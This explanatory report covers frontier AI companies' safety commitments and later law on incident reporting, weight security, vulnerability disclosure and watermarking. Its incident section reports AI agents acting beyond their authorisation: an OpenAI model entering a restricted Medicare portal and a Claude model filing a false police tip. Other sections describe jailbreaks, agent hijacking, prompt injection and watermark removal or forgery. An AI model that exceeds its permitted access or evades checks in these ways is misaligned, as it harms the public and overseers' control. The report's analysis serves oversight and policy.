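Under the UK government's 2023 standard, companies were supposed to share details "at the point of deployment", and Google was at least three weeks late. But Google didn't break any promise in its response to the UK, which described past model cards and a plan to improve its disclosures but never said that a card would accompany each release. Critics therefore had to rely on the commitments Google had signed in Washington and Seoul.

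### How long governments waited to hear about incidents

Companies and governments can exchange information that has little to do with accidents. For example, a company may informally brief officials about a new capability on terms they agree. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) distinguished this from incident reporting, which it defined as formal notification. Companies were slow to set up formal reporting. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no information about any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents.

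On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching the cost of public healthcare entered a restricted part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the agency responsible, Services Australia, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

OpenAI and the Australian government disagreed about what the model had done. OpenAI said the model had reached aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said it had also written files to an internal server. Investigators were still examining this when Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) compared the accounts in late September. Both OpenAI and Albanese said there was no evidence that the model had seen anyone's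 personal records.

Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). Albanese considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The Australian government itself took about two weeks to go public after OpenAI notified it, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) cited emails and texts that revealed delays in Canberra.

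In a smaller case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other times Claude had acted on real websites without authorisation. It called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic took about two months to detect the tip and report it to the police, who called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

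Neither company reported "as soon as possible" if the time is counted from the day of the incident, as the UK government's wording implies. The government had asked for speed when an incident was "indicative of more severe risks", whatever damage it had done. That weakens a defence the companies could argue, that the advice concerned severe cases and nobody suffered serious harm in either of these. An agent that enters a restricted government system while doing ordinary research fits the government's description. The false tip is a more doubtful example, though it would have mattered more if detectives had acted on it.

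The delay in Australia may also have done practical harm. Three other government systems were potentially compromised, and an earlier warning would have let officials examine them sooner.

Both companies eventually came forward, and the police might never have identified the source of a tip that their system had discarded. The government had also suggested publishing summaries of incidents. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Most of the cases dated from May or June, so outsiders learned of them months later.

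### What became law

California and the European Union have turned parts of the 2023 list into legal duties. California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. In the EU, the AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

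| 2023 suggestion | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Inform governments before training | No duty | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations |
| Update them during training | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Keep records that the EU's AI Office can request |
| Report at release | A public report, no later than the release | A full report to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed to assess or reduce risks |
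| Report incidents | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | An initial report within 2 to 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm |
| Report near-misses | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Only as background to a serious incident |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

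California's law follows the companies' existing practice most closely in requiring release reports. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* had proposed making system cards compulsory, and California lets developers use a system card as their report. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part, which Google at first declined to do for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Releases whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model are exempt. A company could try to claim that exemption by calling a model "experimental", but the claim would be hard to defend if it had opened the model to hundreds of millions of people.

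The incident rules would have done less about the events of 2026. California requires developers to report deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither the Medicare breach nor the false tip appears to qualify. The EU Code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which fits the Medicare case better. It is uncertain whether EU regulators would have claimed jurisdiction over a breach in Australia, and the report would have gone to them rather than to the Australian government.

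In both places the deadline is counted from when the company learns of the incident. A developer that takes two months to notice what its agent has done can still report on time, so the deadlines put little pressure on companies to watch their agents more closely. The UK's phrase "after they occur" was stricter on this point, although companies faced no penalty for not following it.

Britain took longer to legislate. During the 2024 election campaign, Peter Kyle said he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, and he then became technology secretary. By February 2025 the government had delayed its plans for an AI law, reportedly to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described the UK's institute as having no access to the model before its release.

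## Security of model weights and reporting of vulnerabilities

A company can decide who tests or uses its model only while it controls the weights. Someone who steals them can use the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or bans, and can remove its safeguards through further training, as with an open-weight model. Inflection warned in its response that people could easily repurpose a leaked model, and Google DeepMind wanted strong security to keep dangerous models from spreading irreversibly. The UK government pointed out that a thief may also take a model before its developer has added any safeguards.

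### The eight security practices

Donelan's department asked the companies how they protected weights, algorithms and training data from theft, and how they limited access to "authorised and trusted parties". The government's published paper was broader, and much of it would apply to any company with valuable secrets.

| Practice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Secure AI systems, infrastructure and supply chains | Check suppliers; test whether attackers can corrupt training data or reconstruct a model from its answers |
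| Know which assets need protection | Track versions of models and data, and be able to return to a safe one |
| Keep staff informed about threats | Train developers and senior leaders |
| Plan for incidents | Prepare staff to respond to attacks on AI systems |
| Monitor systems | Log what users type, since some attacks rely on repeated queries |
| Help customers use AI securely | Make the default settings safe; test security before release |
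| Manage physical, personnel and cyber risks together | Keep a register of risks and review it |
| Reduce the risk from insiders | Screen employees and contractors; make the board responsible |

The assets included a company's own findings about what its models could do wrong, which would be useful to an attacker. The government named hostile states among the possible threats, but it did not say which attackers a company should be able to stop or require any particular control on copying weights. A company with a good general security programme could therefore cover most of the list without explaining how it protected its models.

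### General security and protection of weights

Most of the companies did answer mainly in general terms.

| Company | General security | What it said about weights |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Guarded data centres, two-person code checks, monitoring for insider threats | Its existing physical and digital security covered Titan's weights |
| Anthropic | Secure software standards, which it was adopting | It was introducing approval by two people for access to critical systems |
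| Google DeepMind | Round-the-clock monitoring, an insider-threat team, simulated attacks | It was working on stronger protection for weights open to serious misuse |
| Inflection | Limits on access to data and code | It kept most of its measures secret |
| Meta | Computing environments secured according to each project's sensitivity | It would limit access to unreleased frontier weights to staff who needed it for their jobs |
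| Microsoft | A company-wide programme that required a threat analysis for every product | It encrypted weights and applied stricter controls to highly capable models |
| OpenAI | Outside audits and simulated attacks | It shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft |

Anthropic had the most specific proposal. Its *Security controls including securing model weights* is only a few sentences long and refers readers to its July 2023 post, *Frontier Model Security*. The post recommended "two-party control" for every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier models. Under this arrangement, nobody has permanent access to a critical system. An engineer who needs access must ask a colleague, give a business reason and accept a time limit, so a thief needs more than one stolen password or one bribed employee.

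Anthropic argued that even a small AI company could work this way. It also recommended two existing standards for secure software development, which would let people trace a deployed model back to the company that made it. It suggested that the US government require both measures from AI and cloud companies that wanted government contracts. But Anthropic was still putting its own recommendations into practice and didn't say when it would finish. In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, Gray called the company "aspirational about security" and contrasted it with older technology companies that could point to decades of experience.

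Amazon described its experience of securing data centres at length. Employees who did not normally work in a data centre had to justify each visit, and could enter only the parts they needed for a limited time. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues thought the section on physical security particularly strong. However, a thief can copy weights over a network without entering the building. Amazon required a second engineer to inspect new code, which is close to Anthropic's proposal, but it did not say whether a similar rule applied to copying weights. Amazon's security also mattered to other developers, because its cloud service offered models such as Anthropic's Claude alongside its own Titan.

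The Cambridge reviewers called Microsoft's security controls "excellent" but wanted a stronger commitment to protecting weights, for example through multi-party authorisation, which Anthropic proposed under another name. The government paper they were scoring against did not list this control, but the reviewers had good reason to ask for it. Microsoft encrypted weights in storage and in transit "where applicable", which protects them if someone steals a disk or intercepts a transfer. Encryption does much less against an employee with permission to decrypt the file, or an intruder posing as one. Microsoft also monitored for insider threats and limited data-centre access, but it did not say what its stricter controls for highly capable models were.

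OpenAI was the clearest about who held its weights, although the Cambridge team rated its security slightly below that of the other companies. Outside auditors examined its security programme under SOC 2 Type 2, a common standard for checking whether a company's controls work over a period of time. Customers could read the audit reports, which were better evidence than a company's own description. But OpenAI mentioned the audits while explaining how it protected personal information, and such audits do not necessarily test whether a determined attacker could steal a model.

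Meta lost many of its points on security, but its few sentences about weights were more specific than Amazon's. It promised to restrict access by job and to run a "robust insider threat detection program" for unreleased frontier models. These measures would protect a model only until Meta published it. Inflection said its security was competitive with the best in the field, but that it could not reveal all its measures for security reasons. Keeping some defences secret is sensible, but it left outsiders unable to check the comparison.

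### The 2024 report on Microsoft's security culture

Microsoft's security soon received a much harsher assessment, when a cyber review board found that a hack of its Exchange Online email service had been entirely preventable. In summer 2023, Chinese state-backed hackers forged the tokens that open an email account, using a stolen signing key, a secret code with which Microsoft's systems confirm that a login is genuine. They entered email accounts at 22 organisations, including that of the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, according to TechTarget. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds* (2024) reported that they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department.

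On 2 April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigates major cyber incidents, published its findings on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack. Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quoted the Board as concluding that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". The Board blamed a series of avoidable errors. Fortune (2024) reported that it also criticised Microsoft's lack of sincerity about what the company knew of the breach. The Board urged Microsoft to publish a plan for fundamental security reforms.

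The report concerned email, but it is relevant to Microsoft's response to the UK, in which the company had presented its decades of investment in security as part of the protection for its AI systems and weights. OpenAI had also entrusted Microsoft with its most powerful models, so weaknesses at Microsoft could matter to both companies. The report is not evidence that anyone reached model weights or that Microsoft protected its AI systems equally badly.

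The Board's conclusions came five months after the Cambridge reviewers' own, but Microsoft had disclosed the attack in July 2023, so the reviewers could have taken it into account. However, they scored only written policies, which can describe good controls accurately without showing how well staff maintain them. The attack also illustrates a limit of two-party control, since intruders who can forge an identity may be able to forge the second person's approval too. Anthropic had acknowledged that its proposal would work only if a company got the rest of its security right.

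### Anthropic's stricter standard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Security Standard. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explained that the previous standard, ASL-2, was meant to stop opportunistic attempts to steal weights, and that ASL-3 was meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

Anthropic listed two-party authorisation among its security measures in a report published with the change, almost two years after recommending it. The other measures included controls on changes to its systems and on the software that employees' computers can run. Anthropic also limited how quickly data can leave its systems. The weights of a large model are very large files, so the limit makes them slower to steal and gives security staff more time to notice. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* described the limit as a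 way to detect and prevent theft. Anthropic expected that its first version of all these protections would "almost certainly not be perfect".

The standard excluded "sophisticated insider risk" and most threats from nation states, but still covered states that used known attack methods, according to an Anthropic footnote quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic had widened the exclusion for insiders on 14 May, shortly before it released Opus 4. Until then, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state, according to the policy's change log.

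Anthropic called this a minor revision, which is hard to accept because skilled employees with legitimate access are among the people best placed to steal a model, and the UK government had listed a separate practice for insider threats. Anthropic's controls may still stop some attackers whom the standard excludes. By naming the exclusions, the company also told outsiders more than any of the seven companies had in 2023, when none said which attackers its defences could withstand.

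Anthropic became more pessimistic about stopping the most capable attackers when it rewrote its scaling policy in February 2026. It doubted that it could meet the security requirements of its higher safety levels on its own, according to *Responsible scaling policy v3*, an outside summary. The company cited a report by RAND, a US research institute, which found that robust protection against states was "currently not possible" and would need help from national security agencies. In 2023 Anthropic had already wanted governments to treat AI companies somewhat like operators of critical infrastructure, but by 2026 it considered government help necessary to meet its own higher standards.

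Protecting weights has also become part of legal compliance. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a separate framework for complying with California's Senate Bill 53 and other rules. This framework covers how the company protects weights and responds to safety incidents. Anthropic keeps its scaling policy as a voluntary addition. In November 2026, Amodei gave improving security as one of his two reasons for delaying the company's next training run.

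### Why a model flaw differs from a software bug

A company can keep its model weights secure and still release a model with flaws it has not found. The UK government therefore suggested that companies set up a process for handling outsiders' reports of flaws, publish clear instructions for sending those reports, and decide in advance whom to tell about a confirmed flaw.

Software companies have taken vulnerability reports from outside researchers for years. A researcher who finds a bug usually reports it privately and publishes the details after a delay. The coming publication gives the company a reason to fix the bug quickly, and customers can then install the update. Many companies also pay bug bounties to researchers who report vulnerabilities.

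The government warned that this system does not transfer easily to AI models. One common flaw is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. A jailbreak usually can't be traced to a single faulty line of code. The developer can train the model to refuse that prompt or add a filter, but a reworded version may still work. If a flaw has no reliable fix, publishing it may help attackers without helping defenders. The government thought public reporting might not be justified in such cases, and suggested telling the authorities and affected organisations instead. This is reasonable for the most dangerous flaws, but it removes some of the pressure that a publication date puts on a company.

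A second difficulty is deciding what counts as a flaw. An unauthorised user who can read other people's files has clearly found one, but it is harder to say when a model's answer about chemistry is too helpful, or when a biased or wrong answer is serious enough to report. The government suggested accepting reports of all of these, along with jailbreaks, leaks of private data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Inflection complained that companies disagreed about what a "vulnerability" was and how to judge its severity, and called for common standards. Microsoft had published its own severity ratings for AI flaws, which gave researchers and staff a set of definitions to work from.

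### Bounties and reporting channels in 2023

The companies' reward schemes differed most in what they covered.

| Company | Reward | Reports about a model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $200 to $20,000 | The scheme was for security flaws |
| Microsoft | Up to $15,000 for AI flaws, starting with Bing | New AI categories, but no statement on whether jailbreaks qualified |
| Google DeepMind | Rewards based on severity, with no sums given | Bounties "could include" jailbreaks, misaligned behaviour and dangerous help |
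| Inflection | A closed pilot, with no sums given | Included weaknesses to new kinds of prompt |
| Meta | No sums given | Separate channels for problems with Llama 2 and for risky content |
| Amazon | No reward mentioned | Invited reports on AI products, including new safety risks |
| Anthropic | No public scheme mentioned | No public channel mentioned |

Inflection stated most clearly that its existing bounty, a pilot, covered flaws in the model itself, and said the pilot had already helped its safety team fix problems faster. Google DeepMind described broader coverage, but only as something bounty schemes could offer. Google had extended its own scheme to AI systems but did not specify in its response which reports about those systems it would pay for.

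The scope of a scheme probably matters more than the small gap Gray had questioned between Microsoft's and OpenAI's maximum rewards. A researcher with a new jailbreak cannot claim a $20,000 reward for security flaws if the jailbreak does not qualify. A comparison with Microsoft's own rewards for other products is more informative. It offered up to $250,000 for flaws in some of them, nearly 17 times its maximum for AI.

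Meta accepted reports on model behaviour without paying for them. Users could flag a harmful answer inside Meta's products, and staff would review it and use the results in training. Developers working with Llama 2 had separate addresses for reporting model faults, harmful output, security bugs and licence breaches. These channels made reporting easy, but researchers may need a further incentive to spend weeks on a difficult attack.

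The government had also asked companies to give researchers a legal safe harbour, an assurance that they will not face legal action for looking for flaws and reporting them responsibly. None of the companies offered this in its answer on vulnerabilities, and none published a deadline for fixing a reported flaw. Microsoft dealt with the most severe reports first, and Google tracked repair times internally.

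### Disclosure between companies

A jailbreak or dangerous ability found in one company's model may exist in a competitor's too. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* dealt only with this problem. Anthropic wanted developers to tell one another about significant risks and the measures that reduce them, and promised to share what it learned with governments and other developers.

OpenAI had started a working group on the subject within the Frontier Model Forum. The group planned to begin with weapons, self-replication, deception and manipulation, and to let companies share test results and red-teaming findings in confidence. Google DeepMind reported that some members had already found capabilities and countermeasures in an unnamed "area of security concern" and might use them as a test case.

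Anthropic wrote that it was "piloting" a process with other developers, while Google and Microsoft wrote that they were still working out its scope. Anthropic may have been running an informal trial, or it may have described the same early work more generously. The idea later became the Forum's information-sharing agreement. Little is public about how members use the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether a warning has ever led a company to change a model.

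### Flaws reported since 2023

Government testers have since become an important source of reports. In 2025 the US and UK institutes tested the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and ways to disguise harmful requests with ciphers. Anthropic responded by changing the architecture of its safeguards, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. US testers also found two new flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker take remote control of a user's session and impersonate the user. Their attack combined ordinary software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

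These cases fit the distinction the UK government had drawn. OpenAI could almost immediately fix a vulnerability that depended partly on ordinary software, while Anthropic had to redesign part of its defences against jailbreaks. The testers also had better access than most bounty hunters. Google's outside researchers, for example, had the same access as ordinary users. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* concluded that deeper access made government testing more effective. The UK's AI Security Institute said such work was meant to inform governments about AI's risks as well as help developers improve their security.

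The companies have also developed their own channels. In 2023, Amazon only intended to join information-sharing programmes. It later told the OECD that it shared threat intelligence with other providers and government agencies and was continuing to invest in bug bounties. Anthropic now has a policy for outsiders who report flaws in its systems, which its 2023 answer did not cover.

Anthropic also has a policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, for flaws that it finds in other people's software. The company aims to notify the software's maintainers as soon as possible. It normally plans to share details with defenders after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for others, or after a patch is released. It also promises to have people review the reports and to send them no faster than maintainers can handle.

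Anthropic introduced its Mythos model in April 2026 and offered it to around 50 major organisations. It first required them to keep the flaws they found with it confidential. Critics objected that this could leave smaller organisations open to attack, and Anthropic then allowed participants to share their findings responsibly, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*. In 2023, the UK government had already described the difficulty of deciding whom to tell about a flaw, since the information can alert both attackers and their potential victims.

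A report about a model can lead to much more than a patch. According to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Amazon CEO reportedly raised Anthropic model concerns before government crackdown* (2026), Amazon researchers used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to obtain information that could help with cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told US officials. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with officials. The US government then imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off access to both models worldwide. In 2023 the UK government wrote that "significant restrictions on model use may be warranted" if a sufficiently capable model had flaws its developer could not remove.

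## Watermarks and other identifiers of AI-generated material

Once a user copies a picture or a paragraph out of an AI service, other people may be unable to tell that AI made it. The UK government worried that bad actors would use such material to spread harmful or false information, and that people would lose trust in information generally. It asked companies only to research ways of identifying AI-generated content and to explore both watermarks that survive editing and databases of what their models had produced, so a company could follow all three practices without marking any images.

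The UK government wrote that no identifier was "impossible to circumvent or guaranteed to be technically feasible at scale". It hoped that if the most popular services all used several identifiers, deception would take more effort and money, though skilled deceivers could still manage it.

The question Donelan's department sent the companies was broader. In Amazon's reproduction of it, companies could also answer by describing their rules on acceptable use or their efforts to educate the public. Amazon and Anthropic devoted much of their answers to what they prohibited users from doing.

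### How four methods work and fail

A watermark is part of the content. Some watermarks are visible, such as a logo on an image, and others can be found only with a detector. An invisible watermark stays in the content when someone copies it, but editing weakens the watermark, and an attacker may be able to remove it or add it to other content.

Provenance metadata is a record of where a file came from, attached to the file itself. The leading standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Microsoft founded in 2021 with Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel and Truepic. Software that follows the standard creates the record, signs it cryptographically and binds it to the file, and anyone with a verification tool can read it. But a screenshot copies an image without its record. Resizing an image, converting it to another format or uploading it to a website can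 also remove the record, and plain text has no file structure to hold one.

A classifier is a model trained to recognise AI-generated content, so it can work on material that nobody marked. Its weakness is false alarms. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 98.6% of both real and synthetic recordings, and one recording in 100 is synthetic. Out of 10,000 recordings, it would catch about 99 of the 100 synthetic ones but also flag about 139 real ones, so most of its alarms would be wrong.

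The fourth method is a database of hashes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a piece of content. A developer can store the hash of everything its model produces and later check whether a suspicious item matches, without keeping the content itself. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single letter or pixel, so Google DeepMind described using perceptual hashes, which stay similar after small changes and work much like reverse image search. The database covers only what the developer has logged, and outsiders need permission to search it. The UK government suggested giving auditors and regulators access, with common standards so that one search could cover every company.

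### A text watermark in numbers

Text is the hardest material to mark. The UK government described one approach, in which the model becomes slightly more likely to use certain words. For example, a secret rule might use the last few words to mark half of all possible next words as favoured. When several words would fit, the model is more likely to choose a favoured one. Someone who doesn't know the rule will use favoured words about half the time by chance.

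An unmarked passage of 200 words would therefore contain 100 favoured words on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically stray from the average, is the square root of 200 × ½ × ½, or 7.07. If a detector counts 130 favoured words, that is 30, or 4.2 standard deviations, above the average. Only about one unmarked passage in 75,000 would score that high.

Suppose someone paraphrases the passage and the count falls to 108. That count is 1.1 standard deviations above the average, and about one unmarked passage in seven would score at least as high. A detector set to flag no more than 1% of unmarked passages would require at least 117 favoured words, so it would miss this one.

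A partial rewrite can do this much damage. If the rule depends on the previous four words, each changed word spoils the evidence at its own position and the next four. Changing a quarter of the words at random would leave about 24% of the positions intact (0.75 to the fifth power). About seven of the 30 extra favoured words would survive, bringing the count of favoured words to around 107.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. The paraphrased passage still has 54% favoured words, and a 2,000-word text with the same share would be 3.6 standard deviations above chance.

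Newer methods avoid favouring particular words. A language model normally gives each possible next word a probability and uses a random number to choose among them. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, replaces that random number with one that depends on a secret key and the preceding words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as varied, but someone who knows the digits can later recognise that the game used them.

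This design should not change the quality of the text. Google DeepMind watermarked some of the responses from its Gemini models and found no statistically significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

The newer method still needs more than one acceptable next word. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so that word provides no evidence of a watermark. Factual passages and computer code therefore tend to have weaker watermarks than other writing.

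### What the companies wrote in 2023

Most of the companies concentrated on images and sound.

| Company | Images, sound and video | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "Actively exploring" watermarks and detection tools | No technical method |
| Anthropic | Its public assistant produced only text | Watermarks or hashes might work in some settings |
| Google DeepMind | An image watermark in beta and a classifier for speech from one model | Research on provenance, with no method described |
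| Inflection | Wanted industry standards but described no method of its own | No technical method |
| Meta | A visible watermark on its assistant's images, and source information in some files | A notice that the user was talking to an AI |
| Microsoft | C2PA metadata planned for two image products | No technical method |
| OpenAI | An image classifier under internal test | No technical method |

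Google DeepMind reported the most progress. It had launched SynthID, an invisible watermark for images, in August 2023, but only for cloud customers using the image model Imagen. It acknowledged that extreme changes to an image could defeat the watermark. It also reported 98.6% accuracy for its speech classifier, but only on speech from its own AudioLM model. It did not say how often the classifier mistook real speech for synthetic.

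OpenAI made the most important promise. It said it was developing a way to identify audiovisual content from its models and, once this was ready, would be "deploying it broadly across our new frontier systems". Outsiders could check whether new image and video products carried identifiers. But OpenAI set no deadline and would itself decide when the method was ready. The promise also left out text, ChatGPT's main output.

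Anthropic was the only company to discuss in any detail how to identify text. It warned in *Identifiers of AI-generated material* that marking text below a certain length might be "intractable", and asked governments, companies, academics and civil society to agree on standards first. It said it generally deleted user data within 30 days for business customers' software and 90 days for its consumer service. Anthropic did not say whether it would keep a database of hashes, which could outlast the deleted text.

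Meta's social networks also carry images made with other companies' tools, so it was working with those companies on shared signals that would let one platform recognise an image from another company's generator. Inflection also wanted common standards, particularly to help prevent people from using AI to make sexual images of children. Microsoft was considering fingerprinting, a matching method, as a backup in case metadata failed.

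### How images came to carry two signals

OpenAI kept its promise for images by adding C2PA metadata to pictures from its DALL·E 3 generator, starting in 2024. It joined C2PA's steering committee that May. According to OpenAI's update before the Paris summit, by February 2025 it had also added the metadata to all Sora videos and a watermark to audio from Voice Engine, a voice model it had not yet released generally.

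OpenAI said in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its service for developers now carried both C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. The metadata can hold more information, but the watermark may survive a screenshot. OpenAI also opened a website where anyone can check an image for these signals.

SynthID has expanded well beyond the limited trial Google DeepMind had described. UNU, citing industry coverage, reported that Google now uses it for text, photos, audio and video. Among Google's competitors, OpenAI uses the image watermark and Anthropic uses a version of the text method. In 2023, Google DeepMind wrote only that it was building its models to include watermarking "from the start".

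Amazon also followed through. According to AWS (2024), all images from its Titan generator carried an invisible watermark by default, and a tool for detecting it became generally available in April 2024. Amazon had said it wanted a watermark that could withstand manipulation, but researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found a way to remove the Titan watermark or add it to any image. Amazon fixed the flaw by 13 September 2024.

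The Titan flaw exposed a danger that the UK government's three practices did not cover. Someone could add a forged watermark to a genuine photograph of a war crime or an accident, and the detector would wrongly identify it as AI-generated. The government had been concerned about people removing watermarks to pass off AI images as real.

Identifiers also depend on the websites where people see the content. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, including its C2PA metadata, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and it did so in the video's description, where viewers could easily miss it. Even if OpenAI marked its content as promised, it could not make other companies preserve the metadata or show a label.

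### The EU's marking duty

The UK suggested that developers explore identifiers, which the European Union now requires by law. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that machines can detect them. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, under an amending law called the Digital Omnibus (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Providers that fail to comply now face heavy fines (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

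A voluntary code of practice published on 10 June 2026 sets out how to comply. Its drafters agreed with the UK government that no single method is reliable enough, so they required at least two in most cases. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), signatories must attach digitally signed metadata where the format allows it and embed an invisible watermark. Text of fewer than 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process, is exempt from watermarking. The exemption reflects a difficulty with short text that Anthropic raised in 2023.

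The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* has a separate section for businesses and other organisations that use AI systems. This section covers visible labels for deepfakes and for AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. According to the code, signatories have a simpler way to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act and take on no obligations beyond those in the Act.

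Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the section for providers. Amazon and Inflection were not on the list that the European Commission (2026) updated on 18 November. Amazon must still comply with Article 50 for any of its systems that the article covers, but it has to show compliance another way, as Meta does after refusing the EU's 2025 code.

### Text watermarks after the law

In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had had a working text watermark for some time but had not released it, partly because a survey suggested that some users would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked text. If only one company marks its text, it may lose customers to competitors that don't. The EU's rule reduces that risk by requiring every provider in the EU market to mark text.

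OpenAI announced its watermark for the EU, called textGrain, on 5 October 2026. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, it covers eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and developers anywhere can turn it on. Most ChatGPT text from outside the EU will therefore carry no watermark, even if Europeans later read it.

OpenAI's text watermark is easy to weaken by changing words. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. That falls to 17% when someone changes a quarter of the words. At the 1% error rate, a university that checked 5,000 essays written without AI could expect to wrongly flag about 50.

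OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* called text watermarking an early technology with "significant limitations", which is a fair description of these results. The watermark could help researchers estimate how much of a large collection of text came from ChatGPT, or catch people who copy long answers without editing them. It is much less useful against organised influence campaigns, whose operators have a reason to paraphrase the text and can use another model to do so.

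Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it by region. It also extended the watermark to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that the watermark may be unreliable on six of them if customers change certain settings for how the model chooses words. The problem is more serious for open-weight models, because people who run a model on their own computers control how it chooses words and can leave out this kind of watermark altogether.

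For now, few people can check text for these watermarks. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses, while OpenAI is starting with researchers. Restricting access improves security, because someone with a detector could keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared. In 2023, the UK government advised developers to consider how widely to share such tools. Ball objected that a person who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from a signal that only machines can read. Public tools for checking images partly address this objection, if people think to use them.

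A detected watermark is also weak evidence of who wrote a text. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If Claude only corrects the grammar, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected. If Claude translates a person's essay, it chooses every word of the translation, so the translation carries a watermark even though the ideas are the person's. A school that treated the watermark as proof of cheating could punish a student for using Claude to translate their own work.

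## Misuse monitoring and controls on training data

The UK government wanted companies to catch harmful use of their models as it happened and to check the data they trained those models on. Neither subject was in the July 2023 commitments, so the companies had no existing promise to repeat, and several gave very short answers.

### How the controls on misuse fit together

The UK government wrote its misuse practices for models that people use through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The developer sees every request and can intervene at several points.

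A filter first checks the request and may block or reword it, for example if someone asks for advice on building a weapon. Developers also train the model to refuse such requests and can give it a standing instruction to ignore them. In rejection sampling, the system generates several answers, scores each for harmfulness and shows the user only the least harmful. A second filter checks the answer before the user sees it.

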